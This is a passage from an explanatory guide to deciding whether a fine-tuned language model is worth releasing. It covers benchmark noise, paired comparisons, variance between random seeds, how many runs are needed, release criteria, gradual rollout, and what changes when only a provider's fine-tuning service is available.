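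The ordinary interval can also be too narrow. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. *Position* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends other intervals. Using another AI model to score the answers adds further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

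Some of the noise arises because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The developer can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before an unpaired comparison is significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

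### Losses behind an average gain

The 70 losses in the example are 10% of the questions the starting model answered correctly. They may matter more than the average gain if, for example, most concern drug doses, or if customers rely on answers that used to be right.

Some of the losses may be lucky guesses that the tuned model failed to repeat. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives a correction for multiple-choice tests. If each question has four options and the models pick at random when they lack the answer, the original model's 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones among its 700 right answers. The tuned model is wrong 27% of the time, so about 27 of those lucky answers would turn wrong by chance. The same reasoning removes about 27 of the gains, which leaves about 43 real losses and 73 real gains.

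Updates from the original developers show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. The newer model's accuracy was 1.6 points higher. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it did worse in physics but better in law, economics and psychology. Chance explains part of this, since many questions still appeared to change when Cacioli shuffled the version labels, though fewer than in the real comparison.

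Asking each question once was a poor way to find the changes. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 answers that flipped were on questions with no reliable change. A developer who plans to examine individual errors should therefore ask each question several times.

### Why one run reveals little about a recipe

The paired comparison measures one finished model. A developer who plans to reuse a recipe, perhaps with new data every month, also needs to know how much its results vary between runs, because changing only the random seed can make a large difference.

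Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained it three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions. Formatting may explain part of the low score, since that model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7.

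Other projects found less variation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs on code had a standard deviation below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and of about 0.7 to 1.0 for 7-billion-parameter ones. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents designed the training of a small Qwen model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. Bad data can make the outcome far less stable. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2 on a dataset with 40% of its labels flipped. There was no loss with one seed and a loss of 11% with another, and the model collapsed with a third.

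Fixing the seed would hide the variation between runs without showing whether the recipe works, and it may not even make a run repeatable. In *AQLoRA* (2026), runs with the same seed varied as much as runs with different seeds, because the processors did not do the calculations in exactly the same way each time.

The number of runs a developer needs depends on the standard deviation σ between seeds and the difference Δ they want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two recipes, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each recipe needs about

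2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, estimates σ at about 5 points for a set of reinforcement-learning experiments, which gives the last row of the table.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs to detect 5 points | Runs to detect 3 points | Runs to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |

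The smallest numbers are too low, because a developer needs several runs just to estimate σ. Comparing one recipe with the untuned starting model takes about half as many runs, since the starting model does not vary between seeds.

A developer who needs only one good model can keep the best of several runs, because the differences between runs are real. But the chosen model's score in that comparison will usually be too high, so the developer should test the model again on fresh questions. Verma describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

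### Before training

The first step is to try prompting and retrieval (searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt). Neither changes the model's weights, so neither can cause forgetting, and the developer can undo either immediately.

A good prompt also makes the later comparison fair, because a badly prompted starting model can make training look more effective than it is, as the experiments on Qwen showed. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) found that the gains from prompting and fine-tuning partly overlap.

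Software can help write the prompt. *GEPA* (2025) uses a language model to revise prompts in response to written feedback on earlier attempts, and reports that this can outperform reinforcement learning. Prompts can overfit too, so the developer should keep separate examples for revising prompts, choosing between them and testing the chosen one, as *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) did.

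Fine-tuning sometimes clearly works better than retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a tuned model without retrieval beat the starting model with retrieval on six of seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points. The exception was guessing which of two papers a researcher had cited, which depends on that researcher's earlier work. Retrieval alone reached 54.9% there, tuning alone 53.6%, and the two together 71.6%. Small models may gain the most from tuning. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), it raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting banking requests from 22.2% to 60.5%, while a 4-billion-parameter model gained little on broad tests.

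The second step is to record the starting model's results with the best prompt and retrieval set-up found so far. The developer should save the full answers, not just the scores, because the paired comparison requires them. Running the starting model twice is also worthwhile. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from one model to check that the test detects no change where none exists.

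The third step is to write new tests. An outsider usually can't check the model's original training data directly, but questions written after the model's release can't have been in it. The tests should cover the new task, the abilities that users rely on, refusals of harmful requests and the form of the answers. Real requests are the best source, because the statistical guarantee applies only to inputs like those tested. The developer should use some of the tests to choose settings and save the rest for the final decision.

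The fourth step is to decide before fine-tuning what losses would be acceptable, for example 2 points on arithmetic but none on a list of critical requests. Someone who has already paid for a promising model will find it easy to excuse a loss they would have rejected beforehand.

The developer also has to decide what counts as passing. A common rule is to release a model unless the tests detect harm, but noisier tests make this rule easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model is 20 points worse than the old one, the developer tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 10. The rule releases this model 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is within 5 points releases it less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 kinds of input, one of them harmed slightly more than the developer allowed, the first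 rule released the model 99.7% of the time and the second released it 2.6% of the time.

The stricter rule needs a larger test. Suppose the developer tolerates a loss of 3 points, and fine-tuning changes 17% of the answers without changing the average score. To give this harmless model an 80% chance of passing on one ability, an ordinary paired test needs about 1,200 questions and the distribution-free test needs about 20,000. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on small image classifiers, with only 35 to 37 test images per class, every proposed update failed and they kept the old model. A developer who can't run a large test can accept a wider tolerance or focus on fewer abilities, but should decide this before seeing the results.

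### Trial runs

The fifth step is to run a small trial on at least two starting models, preferably from different families, because a recipe that improves one model can harm another. The trial should include the prompts and tests from the earlier steps. If full runs are expensive, forecasts made early in training can help reject bad settings.

If possible, one of the models should have open training data, so that the developer can measure forgetting on the text it was originally trained on. If an ability declines in that model, the developer knows to test it in the others too, though they may respond differently.

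The sixth step is to repeat the promising runs with several random seeds. If the results vary widely, three runs are too few to establish a gain of 2 points, but they can reveal the variation before the developer relies on a single lucky run. The developer should look at each result as well as the average, because users will receive only one of the models, and it could come from a bad run.

### Deciding on a release

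The seventh step is to compare every answer that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If there are too many to read, the developer can read all the critical ones and a random sample of the others. This can reveal a pattern that the average hides, or show that an apparent loss is a fault in the test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that common-sense scores fell by 3.0 points across all 12 of their tuned models. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the scores rose by 1.7 points.

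The developer can then apply the limits set earlier. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release check for a 4-billion-parameter model that trains repeatedly on tasks it proposes. A new version must improve significantly in a paired sign test and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier test suite, and a check that nobody ran counts as a failure.

The hypothetical tuned model would pass the sign test, because if gains and losses were equally likely, 170 changed answers would include at least 100 gains only about 1.3% of the time. The limit on earlier tests is less strict than it looks because it applies to the measured scores, so a version that was really 6 points worse could pass by luck.

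Small permitted losses can also add up over several releases. Five updates that each lose 2 points leave the model 10 points worse, so the developer should compare each version with the original model as well as the previous one.

The last step is to release the model gradually and keep the old weights. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 requests, a test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. A service that receives 100,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the tuned model would produce about five such failures on the first day. Someone has to notice them, so the developer should record complaints and have people review a sample of the answers.

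Using the old model for selected requests is harder than keeping it as a backup for all of them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the previous version. No single measure of risk worked for every task and update. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear overall gain, 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems, and they chose the measure after seeing the results. If something goes wrong with a LoRA fine-tune, a developer can return all requests to the old model just by removing the added parameters.

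### When only a provider's service is available

Customers of a fine-tuning service can follow most of the procedure, because it relies on comparing answers. The table shows what changes.

| Step | With only a provider's service |
|---|---|
| Try prompting and retrieval | No change, and success avoids dependence on a tuned model that the provider can withdraw |
| Record the starting model's results | Also note the exact model version and date, since the provider may retire it |
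| Write new tests | Write the questions after the release of the latest version, not the original one |
| Set acceptable losses | No change, but the customer can test only the answers |
| Try two starting models | Use two of the provider's models, or add an open-weight one |
| Repeat seeds | Submit the same file several times and pay for each run |
| Compare changed answers | Ask each question several times if the service does not reveal probabilities |
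| Release gradually and keep the old weights | Keep access to the untuned model and save the training file, since the weights stay with the provider |

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing customers who still use the company's self-serve fine-tuning can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI's platform for running tests is also scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, so customers should store their tests and saved answers on their own systems.

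A developer who moves to a replacement model has to repeat the comparison. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that replacing the base model beneath a task-specific adapter can make many previously correct answers wrong, especially when the average improvement is small.
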